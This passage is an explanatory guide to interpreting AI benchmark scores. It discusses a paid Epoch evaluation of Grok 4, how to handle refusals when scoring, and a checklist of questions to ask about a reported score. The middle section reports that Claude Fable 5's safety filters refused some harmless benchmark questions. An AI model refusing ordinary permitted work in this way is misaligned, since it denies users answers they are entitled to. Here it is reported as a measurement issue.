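Independent testers also have constraints. xAI, the developer of Grok 4, paid Epoch to evaluate the model on FrontierMath. Epoch published a Tier 4 score of 2%, so the payment evidently didn't lead to a flattering result. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong under its rules. These errors probably lowered Grok's score only slightly, since it solved just one problem.

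Two careful testers can also publish different scores for the same model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how that model's safety filters blocked some harmless benchmark questions.

When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, the tester could count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. On a simple pass rate, the choice could move the score by up to about eight points. Counting refusals as failures shows what a user of Fable 5 alone would get, since the fallback score includes answers from Opus 4.8.

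### Questions to ask about a reported score

- Which model took the test, and when?
- Is the number a pass rate or a mean score, and what was the pass mark?
- What did the model have to do, and what did people do for it?
- How well did qualified people do on the same tasks?
- Who wrote the test, who ran it, and who or what graded the answers?
- Which scaffold and budget did the model have, and did its rivals have the same?
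- If the score rose or fell, did the test change too?
- If the report is about a discovery, who checked that it was new?
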